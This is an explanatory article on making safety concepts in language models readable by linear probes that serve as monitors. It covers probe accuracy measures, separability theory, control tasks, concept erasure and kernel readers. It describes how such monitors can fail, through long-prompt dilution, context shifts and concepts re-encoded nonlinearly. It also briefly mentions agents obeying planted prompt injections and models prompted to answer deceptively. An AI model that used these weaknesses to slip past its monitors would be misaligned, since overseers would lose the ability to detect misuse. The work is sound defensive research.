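# Training language models so that safety concepts can be read by linear probes

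## Linear readability and why a developer would train for it

A linear probe is a small classifier that detects a concept, such as harmfulness or deception, from the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method as a way to study neural networks. It found that a linear classifier could separate the classes more easily at each deeper layer of the networks examined. AI companies have since used probes to monitor for misuse, mainly because probes add little computation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that a probe reuses numbers the model computes anyway.

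How well a probe works depends on how the model encodes the concept, and training determines the encoding. Developers might therefore choose training data, objectives or extra labels that make safety concepts detectable by a probe. They may not succeed, and even if they do, the model may not be easier to monitor.

### The practical case

A developer who wants to check every request and reply can have a second language model read all the traffic, but this can double the running cost. A probe adds only a weighted sum to the computation the first model has already done. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for a single token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 numbers per layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations, while a small separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.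 The team, at Anthropic, ran a probe-based monitoring system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe screened every exchange and escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. Their findings informed the probes that now screen Gemini users' requests for cyber misuse.

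A linear probe takes less compute than a second language model, but it can detect only what a weighted sum of the first model's activations brings out. A second model can read the text itself and reason about it. If the first model encodes harmfulness one way in plain English requests and another way in requests buried in code, a probe fitted on the plain requests may miss the buried ones.

### Activations, probes and scores

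A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it computes a vector of numbers, often several thousand of them, called the activation. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so a ten-token request produces 800 activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared layers of that model and fitted its probes on layer 31.

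The model's training shapes these numbers in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. For example, it learns to give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as requests for malware paired with refusals. Neither phase ordinarily rewards the model for making harmfulness easy to find in its activations.

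To fit a probe, the developer takes labelled texts, say a thousand harmful and a thousand harmless requests, runs the model on them and stores the activations $x$ from one layer. The probe has one weight per entry of the activation and an offset $b$, and it outputs

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and leaves the model alone. With three-entry activations, weights $(1, 0, 2)$ and no offset, the activation $(2, -1, 0.5)$ scores 3 and the activation $(0.5, 3, -0.5)$ scores $-0.5$; a threshold of 1 flags the first and passes the second. A request has many tokens, so the developer must also pick a way to combine their scores. The simplest is the average.

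A concept is linearly readable when a new linear probe, fitted after the model's training and not used in it, detects the concept well on texts held out from the fitting. Detection is commonly measured in two ways. The AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to what an operator experiences. The operator sets the threshold so that, say, only 1% of harmless requests raise an alarm, then measures the share of harmful requests that do.

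A high AUC alone is weak evidence that a monitor is usable, because the monitor may still catch few harmful requests at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Suppose that, out of 100 harmless requests, five score higher than every harmful request and the other 95 score lower than all of them. The AUC is 0.95, but a 1% limit on false alarms forces the threshold above at least four of those five, and therefore above every harmful request, so the monitor catches nothing. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested had an average AUC above 0.95 on their development data, yet on test data at 1% false positives it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used a monitor to predict whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool result it had just read. The AUC was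 0.922, but at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms, the monitor caught none of 38 positive cases. The sample was small (Gao had set 40 as the minimum), and each case bundled ten attempts, so a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt would become 40% per case if the attempts were independent.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Why should a weighted sum pick up a concept at all? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three different ideas under that name:

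- **Differences between paired words.** The vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" runs parallel to "woman" minus "man", so one direction stands for male/female.
- **Measurement.** A linear probe can predict the concept, for example whether the next word will be French or English.
- **Intervention.** Adding a certain vector to the activation switches the output from English to French and leaves other concepts, such as the sex of the person described, as they were.

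In the 2023 talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch stressed that there is no obvious reason for these to coincide. The paper shows when they do. A language model gives the next word $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma(y))$, where $\lambda$ is the vector for the context so far and $\gamma(y)$ is the vector for the word. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore $\lambda \cdot (\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}))$. If every such word pair differs along the same direction, that direction works as a probe for the whole concept. A companion theorem shows that moving the context vector along a matching direction raises the probability of the target concept without changing concepts that can vary independently of it. A probe fitted on data can also pick up correlated concepts. For example, if the French texts in the data were mostly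 about men, a probe for French would partly detect maleness.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorems apply only to the last layer. Experiments, however, tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has a settled explanation for this mismatch.

The direction along which a concept changes the activation (the concept direction) need not match the weights of the best probe for it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". If, for instance, "cat" adds $(1, 0)$ to the activation and "happy" adds $(1, 1)$, a probe with weights $(1, 0)$, the cat direction itself, gives a happy text without cats a score of 1, the same as a text about a cat. The weights $(1,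 -1)$ cancel the happy part and detect cats perfectly. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue more generally that probe weights and steering vectors are different kinds of mathematical object, which respond differently to a change of coordinates even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers.

Garg and colleagues also prove that a layer needs more neurons when its features must be linearly readable. Suppose a layer stores $m$ features as directions, and any one text activates at most $k$ of them. A number of neurons proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough if the decoder can be any procedure, but the number needed grows roughly with $k^2$ if the decoder must be linear. A model can therefore store more features than linear probes can read, which is one reason not to expect every safety concept to be linearly readable unless developers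 train for it.

### Four claims to keep apart

Statements that a model "encodes" harmfulness can mean any of these:

1. The information is present: some procedure, however complicated, could recover the concept from the activation.
2. A linear probe reads it.
3. The probe still works in new contexts.
4. The model uses what the probe reads.

A model can contain information that linear probes read poorly under one label and well under another. Lee and colleagues recount an example from a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when classifying the piece on a square as black or white, but 99% when classifying it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one label into the other. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation has to name the model,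 the layer, the exact feature and the dataset. For safety work, the choice between labels such as "harmful" and "against policy" could matter in the same way.

Some changes of context harm linear probes much more than others. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* found that probes on prompts still work when the batch size or numerical precision changes between fitting and use. But when Kramár and colleagues fitted an averaging linear probe on short prompts, it missed 13.69% of short cyberattack requests and 99.13% of those hidden in very long prompts. Much of this failure came from the averaging, which dilutes a brief request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. When they used the maximum of a running average instead, the miss rate on long prompts fell to 1.73%, though the monitor then flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts. A better probe can therefore sometimes fix what looks like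 a bad encoding without retraining the model, and developers have to weigh training for readability against that option.

Testing whether the model uses the signal requires intervention, because a probe's accuracy alone cannot show this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe may detect a correlate, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how its word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on it.

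Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a finer test on a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. They split the activation into many component features and measured how often deleting some of them flipped the model's answer between true and false. Deleting 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the answer flipped 13% of answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting 16 features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and deleting 16 random features flipped 1%. When the team ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the rates were about 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only features, so the two sets differ in degree.

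A monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the signal that the probe reads, as long as the signal keeps tracking the behaviour. But in that case further training could break the link between signal and behaviour, because nothing in the model's own computation depends on the signal.

### Same accuracy, different layout

The gap between a probe that works and a probe that carries over to new contexts has a geometric form, and four points are enough to show it. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, use handwritten digits with two concepts, parity (odd or even) and magnitude (small or large). Here are two ways a network could lay them out, with coordinates chosen for easy arithmetic:

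| Digit | Parity and magnitude | Square | Tetrahedron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | odd, small | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | even, small | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| 7 | odd, large | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| 8 | even, large | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

A probe fitted on all four digits reads parity perfectly in both layouts. Its weights are $(1, 0)$ in the square and $(0, 1, 0, 1)$ in the tetrahedron, with a threshold of 0.5 in each. A probe can read magnitude just as easily.

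Suppose the parity probe is fitted on the small digits alone. In the square, going from 1 to 2 means moving by $(1, 0)$, and a probe with those weights also separates 7 from 8. In the tetrahedron, the same step is $(-1, 1, 0, 0)$, and a probe with those weights gives both 7 and 8 a score of zero, so it can't tell them apart. If a model represents harmfulness and language the way the tetrahedron represents parity and size, a developer who fits a harmfulness monitor only on English text will see it pass every test in English and then fail in other languages.

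The abstraction score puts a number on the difference. Take a concept and a context, meaning a fixed setting of all the other concepts. Subtract the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it, which gives the concept direction $\Delta$ in that context. Do the same in a second context and compute the cosine similarity:

$$\frac{\Delta_1 \cdot \Delta_2}{\lVert \Delta_1 \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_2 \rVert}.$$

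Wang and colleagues call this quantity the parallelism score. With more than two contexts, it is averaged over all pairs. For parity, the square scores 1 because both directions are $(1, 0)$, and the tetrahedron scores 0 because $(-1, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, -1, 1)$ are perpendicular. The idea comes from neuroscience, where Bernardi, Benna and colleagues studied it in brain recordings in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020).

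Intermediate scores need careful interpretation because cosines depend on the choice of coordinates, as Park and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both emphasise. Stretching one axis of activation space leaves a score of 1 unchanged, because parallel lines stay parallel, but can raise or lower a score of 0.6. The tetrahedron is also better than the square for some purposes. A linear probe can read any grouping of the four digits in the tetrahedron, including 1 and 8 against 2 and 7, which no weighted sum can separate in the square. A network that gives each concept one consistent direction loses some of that flexibility.

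### What a developer can change

Developers can influence how a model lays out concepts in its activations through the training data, the objective and added supervision. They can choose which texts the model trains on and how often a concept appears in them. Lee and colleagues report that linear structure for relations such as country and capital correlates with frequent co-occurrence in the pretraining text, though nobody has shown that frequency is the whole cause. Developers can also change the objective, which is the quantity that training pushes up or down, by adding a term that penalises activations in which harmful and harmless requests overlap. With added supervision, they label the concept and train the model to predict those labels, either in its output or from a hidden layer. For simple networks, Wang and colleagues prove that training on the concept labels produces the square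 layout.

Most experiments that deliberately vary these factors test harmful requests, toxicity or the presence of certain words. Very few test deception, so we can only conjecture that results for the other concepts apply to it.

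## When labels can be separated by a linear reader

A probe that perfectly separates the harmful requests it was fitted on from the harmless ones may have found a signal of harmfulness, or it may just have enough weights to separate those requests under any labels. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings that a linear classifier can reproduce. This result is now usually cited from a 1965 journal article.

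Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and give each a plus or a minus, which can happen in $2^N$ ways. Suppose that the points are in general position, meaning that any $d$ of them are linearly independent, as random points almost surely are. A linear classifier without an offset can then reproduce exactly

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

of the labellings. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. If some boundary that separates the old points passes through the new one, a slight nudge puts the new point on either side, and one labelling becomes two. Otherwise it stays one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that double is $C(N,d-1)$, and

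$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1).$$

For four points in two dimensions, the formula gives $2(1+3) = 8$ linearly separable labellings out of 16. The fraction is exactly half whenever $N = 2d$.

Let $d$ be 4,096, a common activation size. A linear probe can then separate every labelling of up to 4,096 examples, and half of the labellings of 8,192. The separable share falls abruptly around 8,192, from all but about five in a million at 7,800 examples to only about five in a million at 8,600. (An offset counts as one more dimension, which shifts these numbers by one or two.) A developer who fits a probe on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests and sees 100% training accuracy has therefore learned nothing about harmfulness, since random labels would have given the same result.

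Real activations are less spread out than random points. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, split such data into components and prove that half of the labellings stop being separable when the number of examples reaches twice the dimension of the smallest linear space that any component spans. If the activations for a set of requests spanned only 500 of the 4,096 dimensions, this threshold would be 1,000 examples, and separating 2,000 requests would be real evidence. Because the layer's width alone doesn't determine the threshold, a developer can shuffle the labels, refit the probe and check whether it still separates the requests.

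Cover also asked how far the training examples determine the label of a new point. He called the point ambiguous if one boundary that separates the training examples puts it on the plus side and another puts it on the minus side. For $N$ randomly labelled examples in $d$ dimensions, with $d$ large, nearly every new point is ambiguous up to $N = 2d$, and beyond that the ambiguous share falls as $1/(N/d-1)$. At $d = 4{,}096$, half of new points are still ambiguous with 12,288 examples, and a tenth are with about 45,000. Cover's analysis does not include the tendency of real classes to cluster, which lets probes generalise from far fewer examples. Testing on held-out data is the only way to find out whether a particular concept clusters like this.

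### Control labels

Held-out accuracy can also mislead if the probe memorises something that recurs in the test set. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They fitted probes for part of speech on ELMo, an early language model, and then fitted the same kinds of probe on control labels, which gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, but a probe can still score well by recognising words, because most test words also occur in training.

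A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control labels. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two accuracies its selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the hidden-layer probe, so the hidden-layer probe's high accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the control labels to 80.6% but barely changed accuracy on parts of speech, which was 97.2%. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

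*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but criticises this one. The paper points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, whereas the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best probe for the control task simply memorises each word's tag. The control therefore measures how well a probe can memorise words but doesn't test for other shortcuts.

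A control can instead target the shortcut that a developer suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Early positions in the chain succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other link between the states and their labels. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. For a harmfulness probe, the equivalent control would shuffle labels within each topic. If the probe did about as well with the shuffled labels, it was probably detecting topics such as chemistry or computer security.

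### Kernels and nonlinear readers

Some labels can't be separated by any linear probe, even when there are only four examples. In the square layout of the previous section, this happens when 2 and 7, at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, are positive and 1 and 8, at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, are negative. This is the XOR problem, where a point is positive when exactly one of its coordinates is 1. For any weights and offset, the scores of the two positive points add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, and so do the scores of the two negative points, so the positive points can't both score above a threshold while the negative points both score below it. A line with an offset can produce 14 of the 16 labellings of the square, all except XOR and its reverse.

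Adding the product $x_1x_2$ as a third coordinate makes the labels linearly separable. The score $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ is 1 at both positive points and 0 at both negative ones, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. The nonlinearity has to come before the weighted sum, because applying a nonlinear function to the finished sum leaves the boundary straight. Garg and colleagues prove that adding an offset and a nonlinear function after the sum does not significantly increase the number of features a layer can store in readable form.

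Kernel methods get the extra coordinates without listing them. A kernel is a function $k(x,z)$ that measures the similarity of two examples and equals the dot product of their expanded coordinates. For two-entry activations, for instance, $(x\cdot z + 1)^2$ is a dot product in a six-dimensional space that includes the product $x_1x_2$. A kernel reader scores a new activation $z$ by its similarity to the $N$ training examples,

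$$f(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,k(x_i,z),$$

so fitting it means choosing one coefficient $\alpha_i$ per example.

With the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,z) = \exp(-\gamma\lVert x-z\rVert^2)$, the expanded space has infinitely many dimensions. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) note in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* that the matrix $K$ of similarities between any number of distinct points always has full rank. The equation $K\alpha = y$ therefore has an exact solution for any list of labels $y$, and the reader reproduces the labels perfectly. If no two requests produce identical activations, some reader separates any set of harmful requests from any set of harmless ones. This is also true of an untrained model, so the existence of such a reader is little evidence of what training achieved.

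### What training can change

Training can, however, change how easily a reader finds the boundary. One measure of this is the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The perceptron, an early algorithm for fitting linear classifiers, corrects its weights after each mistake. A classical theorem shows that it makes at most $(R/m)^2$ mistakes before it separates the data, where $R$ is the length of the longest activation and $m$ is the margin. This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions.

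In the XOR example, we can treat the offset as the weight on a constant entry of 1. If the third coordinate is $x_1x_2$, the weights above then give a margin of 0.2 and a bound of 100 mistakes. If the model represents the product only faintly, as $0.01x_1x_2$, the points are still separable, but the weight on the third coordinate has to change from $-2$ to $-200$, the margin shrinks to 0.0025, and the bound rises to about 480,000. Small amounts of noise would also flip the answer. Training that strengthened the faint coordinate would make the probe much easier to fit without changing whether the points are separable.

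Another measure compares the label with the strongest directions of the representation. Let $K$ be the matrix of dot products between the activations of $n$ examples, after subtracting their average, and let $y$ hold the labels as $+1$ and $-1$. The kernel-target alignment is

$$A(K,y) = \frac{y^\top K y}{n\,\lVert K\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. It is the cosine similarity between $K$ and an ideal kernel, $yy^\top$, that equals $+1$ for two examples of the same class and $-1$ for two of different classes.

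For a calculation by hand, put the digits 1, 2, 7 and 8 from the previous section at $(-1,-1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The first coordinate gives parity and the second gives magnitude. The dot products are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&-2\\0&2&-2&0\\0&-2&2&0\\-2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Eight entries of $K$ have absolute value 2 and the rest are 0, so $\lVert K\rVert_F = \sqrt{32} \approx 5.66$. For parity, $y = (-1,1,-1,1)$ and $y^\top K y = 16$, so the alignment is $16/(4\times 5.66) \approx 0.71$. The table also includes the same square stretched threefold along the parity axis, and the tetrahedron, in which each digit has its own dimension.

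| Layout | Parity | Magnitude | 1 and 8 against 2 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Square, parity stretched | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Tetrahedron | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

A linear probe can separate every label in the table whose alignment is above zero, including magnitude in the stretched square, but some labels take more training steps to fit. If a developer fits the probe by gradient descent on the squared error, the error along each principal direction (eigenvector) of $K$ shrinks at a rate set by that direction's eigenvalue. In the stretched square, the eigenvalues are 36 for parity and 4 for magnitude. With a step size of 0.01, ten steps leave about 1% of the initial error for parity and 66% for magnitude. A developer with few labels, who has to stop early or penalise large weights to avoid memorising them, will get a good parity probe and a poor magnitude probe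 from the same activations.

Alignment is limited as a training target because it depends on the scale of each coordinate. Stretching one axis raises alignment without adding information, and a developer could get the same benefit by rescaling the activations before fitting. Alignment also differs from the abstraction score, which is 1 for parity in both versions of the square.

### Erasing a concept from linear readers

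Work on erasure approaches the question from the other side, by asking what has to go before a linear reader fails. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear reader beats a constant guess exactly when every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the label. For a yes/no label $Z$ with a share $p$ of positive examples,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z) = p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=0]\big),$$

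so the condition amounts to the two classes having the same average activation.

Here, "beats" means having a lower average loss, where the loss is convex, like the one ordinary logistic regression minimises. With such a loss, replacing every example with the average of its class never raises a linear reader's loss. If the class averages are the same, this replacement turns every example into the same point, so the reader can do no better than a constant. If the averages differ, logistic regression can improve on the constant by giving some weight to the difference.

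LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while making their average the same for every label. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part that covaries with the label, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no concept, it removes at most one direction. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

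They also erased linearly encoded information about part of speech at every layer of several language models. LLaMA-7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, but stayed at 0.69 when they erased the same number of random directions instead. This is good evidence that the model uses that information. However, the size of the effect depends on the erasure method. An older method that also removes linear information, but changes more of the activation, raised the loss to 3.24.

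A concept can survive this kind of erasure in nonlinear form. In the XOR square, both classes average $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the covariance is zero and LEACE would change nothing, yet a reader that also uses the product $x_1x_2$ can recover the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that zero covariance does not guarantee an AUC of 0.5, even for a linear score. Suppose that, along some direction, all harmless requests sit at 0, while 75 of 100 harmful requests sit at 1 and the other 25 at $-3$. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression gives this coordinate a weight of zero. But the coordinate has an AUC of 0.75, and a threshold of 0.5 catches 75 harmful requests with no false alarms. Logistic regression can therefore miss a signal that a different linear rule would use.

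Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove nonlinear information by erasing a concept in the expanded space of a kernel. They trained a classifier to predict the concept and a projection to prevent that prediction, then trained a network to reproduce the erasure in the original vectors. They tested the method on gender in GloVe, a set of word vectors. Before erasure, every kernel classifier they tried predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using the same kernel and settings averaged 59%. A polynomial classifier with different settings still reached 98%, and a small neural network reached 97% whichever kernel they had used for the erasure.

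Blocking one kind of reader therefore did little to stop the others. A later paper, *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), starts from this difficulty and tries to train models to represent harmfulness linearly. Belrose and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that a model trained with a concept erased at each layer might learn to encode it nonlinearly. If a linear probe fails after further training, a safety team should therefore not assume that the model has lost the concept.

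### Recursive Feature Machines

If a concept is partly nonlinear, a kernel reader may detect it better than a linear probe, and it can also show which directions matter. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use a method called the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) for this. It starts from a kernel that depends on the distance between activations,

$$K_M(x,z) = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M(x-z)}\Big),$$

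where $L$ sets the scale and the matrix $M$ determines how much each direction counts. At first $M$ is the identity, so all directions count equally. The method then repeats two steps:

1. Fit a kernel reader $f$ to the labelled activations.
2. Replace $M$ by the average of $\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top$ over the training examples, where $\nabla f(x)$ is the direction in which the reader's score changes fastest at $x$.

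Directions that strongly affect the score get more weight in the next round. After the last round, the leading eigenvectors of $M$ are the concept directions. If the reader were $f = x_1$, every gradient would be $(1,0)$ and $M$ would pick out only the $x_1$ direction. For the XOR reader $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, the gradients at the four corners are $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and $M$ is the identity, so both directions matter equally and neither is enough alone. The method can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept.

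Beaglehole and colleagues compared RFM with linear and logistic regression on harmful agent requests (AgentHarm), toxic chat messages (ToxicChat) and truthful or untruthful answers (TruthGen). The table gives the F1 score for the best single layer of each model. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of positive cases caught.

| Benchmark and model | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
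|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.564 |
| AgentHarm, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.850 | 0.669 | 0.731 |
| AgentHarm, Gemma-2-9B | 0.736 | 0.684 | 0.736 |
| ToxicChat, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.609 |
| ToxicChat, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.686 | 0.734 | 0.683 |
| ToxicChat, Gemma-2-9B | 0.627 | 0.672 | 0.676 |
| TruthGen, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.872 |
| TruthGen, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
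| TruthGen, Gemma-2-9B | 0.881 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

RFM is clearly ahead on AgentHarm for the two Llama models, while linear regression beats it on ToxicChat for all three models. On TruthGen, the two methods differ by at most 0.01. TruthGen labels whether a text is true, not whether the model reading it is being deceptive, so its results provide little evidence about deception probes.

Even the large gap on AgentHarm is weak evidence that harmfulness is encoded nonlinearly, because a linear reader closed most of it by using more layers. Beaglehole and colleagues used linear regression to combine linear readers from all layers of Llama-3.3-70B, which raised the score from 0.669 with a single-layer linear probe to 0.825. RFM reached 0.850 from one layer.

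## Why supervising a concept gives it a consistent direction

A network can predict its training data equally well from either the square or the tetrahedron described earlier, so good predictions don't guarantee that harmfulness has the same direction in every context. Researchers studying disentangled representations ran into this problem first. In a disentangled representation, each factor behind the data, such as the shape or colour of an object in a picture, changes a separate part of the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that a learning method cannot work out from unlabelled data which factors to separate.

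With two factors, a rotation is enough to show why. Suppose that two independent numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, determine every picture in a dataset, and that both follow a standard normal distribution. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and normally distributed, and they determine $z_1$ and $z_2$, so the same pictures could have come from them. A representation that separates $z_1$ from $z_2$ mixes $u_1$ and $u_2$, and unlabelled pictures can't show which pair is the real one, however many there are. The theorem covers any independent factors with a continuous distribution. If the factors aren't normal, one can convert each to a normal variable by matching percentiles, rotate, and convert back.

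Yes/no concepts have a similar problem. Let $h$ be $+1$ for harmful requests and $-1$ for harmless ones, let $r$ be $+1$ for role-play and $-1$ for plain requests, and suppose that all four combinations are equally common. The product $hr$ is then, like $h$, $+1$ half the time and independent of $r$. A model could arrange the four kinds of request in a square with axes $r$ and $h$, or in one with axes $r$ and $hr$. Both squares have the same corners, but in the second, harmfulness is the XOR of the two coordinates, so no linear probe can read it.

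*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that some unsupervised methods may find the right factors despite the theorem, because real data have structure it ignores. Locatello and colleagues found no method that did so reliably. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets, and the random seed and settings mattered more than the choice of method. They also couldn't pick out the good models without labels.

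A few labels are enough to break the tie. If someone labels some pictures with their value of $z_1$, then $z_1$ matches the labels exactly, while $u_1$ correlates with them at only 0.71. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 52,000 models on four image datasets. With as few as 100 labelled pictures, between 0.01% and 0.5% of each dataset, the team could choose well-disentangled models from a batch trained without labels. Adding the labels to the training loss worked better still. Both approaches still worked when the labels were rounded to five values, had a 10% chance of being random, or covered only two of the factors. The team recommends labelling many factors coarsely instead of a few precisely.

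This is encouraging for developers who can label only a few examples, but the pictures came from datasets in which a few known factors, such as shape, size and position, account for all the variation. The 2018 study also found no sign that disentangled representations let a classifier learn new tasks from fewer examples, so using labels to control what a representation separates may not make it more useful for other purposes.

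### Clean labels in a network with one hidden layer

Labels can also fix the geometry. Wang and colleagues studied a network that computes

$$\hat y = W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b),$$

where $\phi$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty on the squares of all the weights. The targets are $d$ yes/no labels, coded as $+1$ and $-1$, and every combination of labels has the same number of examples. The inputs can be uncorrelated with one another, like the corners of the tetrahedron. They can also be "target-aligned", meaning that the parts of the input that line up with the labels are at least as strong as the parts that don't.

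Under these conditions, and with at least $2d$ hidden neurons, every global minimum of the loss gives each label an abstraction score of exactly 1. Up to scale, the kernel of the hidden layer equals the kernel of the labels plus a constant. The constant cancels when one activation is subtracted from another, so the hidden activations have the same geometry as the labels. All examples with the same labels have the same hidden activation.

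The neurons in these solutions specialise. Each one responds to one value of one label. With parity and magnitude as the labels, four neurons are enough, one each for odd, even, small and large. Up to scale, the digits then have these activations:

- 1 (odd, small): $(1,0,1,0)$
- 2 (even, small): $(0,1,1,0)$
- 7 (odd, large): $(1,0,0,1)$
- 8 (even, large): $(0,1,0,1)$

The steps from 1 to 2 and from 7 to 8 are both $(-1,1,0,0)$, so parity has a single direction, as in the square.

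The weight penalty rules out the tetrahedron, which would fit the labels just as well. Suppose each of the four digits has its own input dimension and all weights are penalised equally. A network with the four specialised neurons can reproduce the labels with squared weights that sum to as little as about 8.8. A network with one neuron per digit, which keeps the tetrahedron, needs at least 10.1. The sum is smaller with specialised neurons because two digits share each of them.

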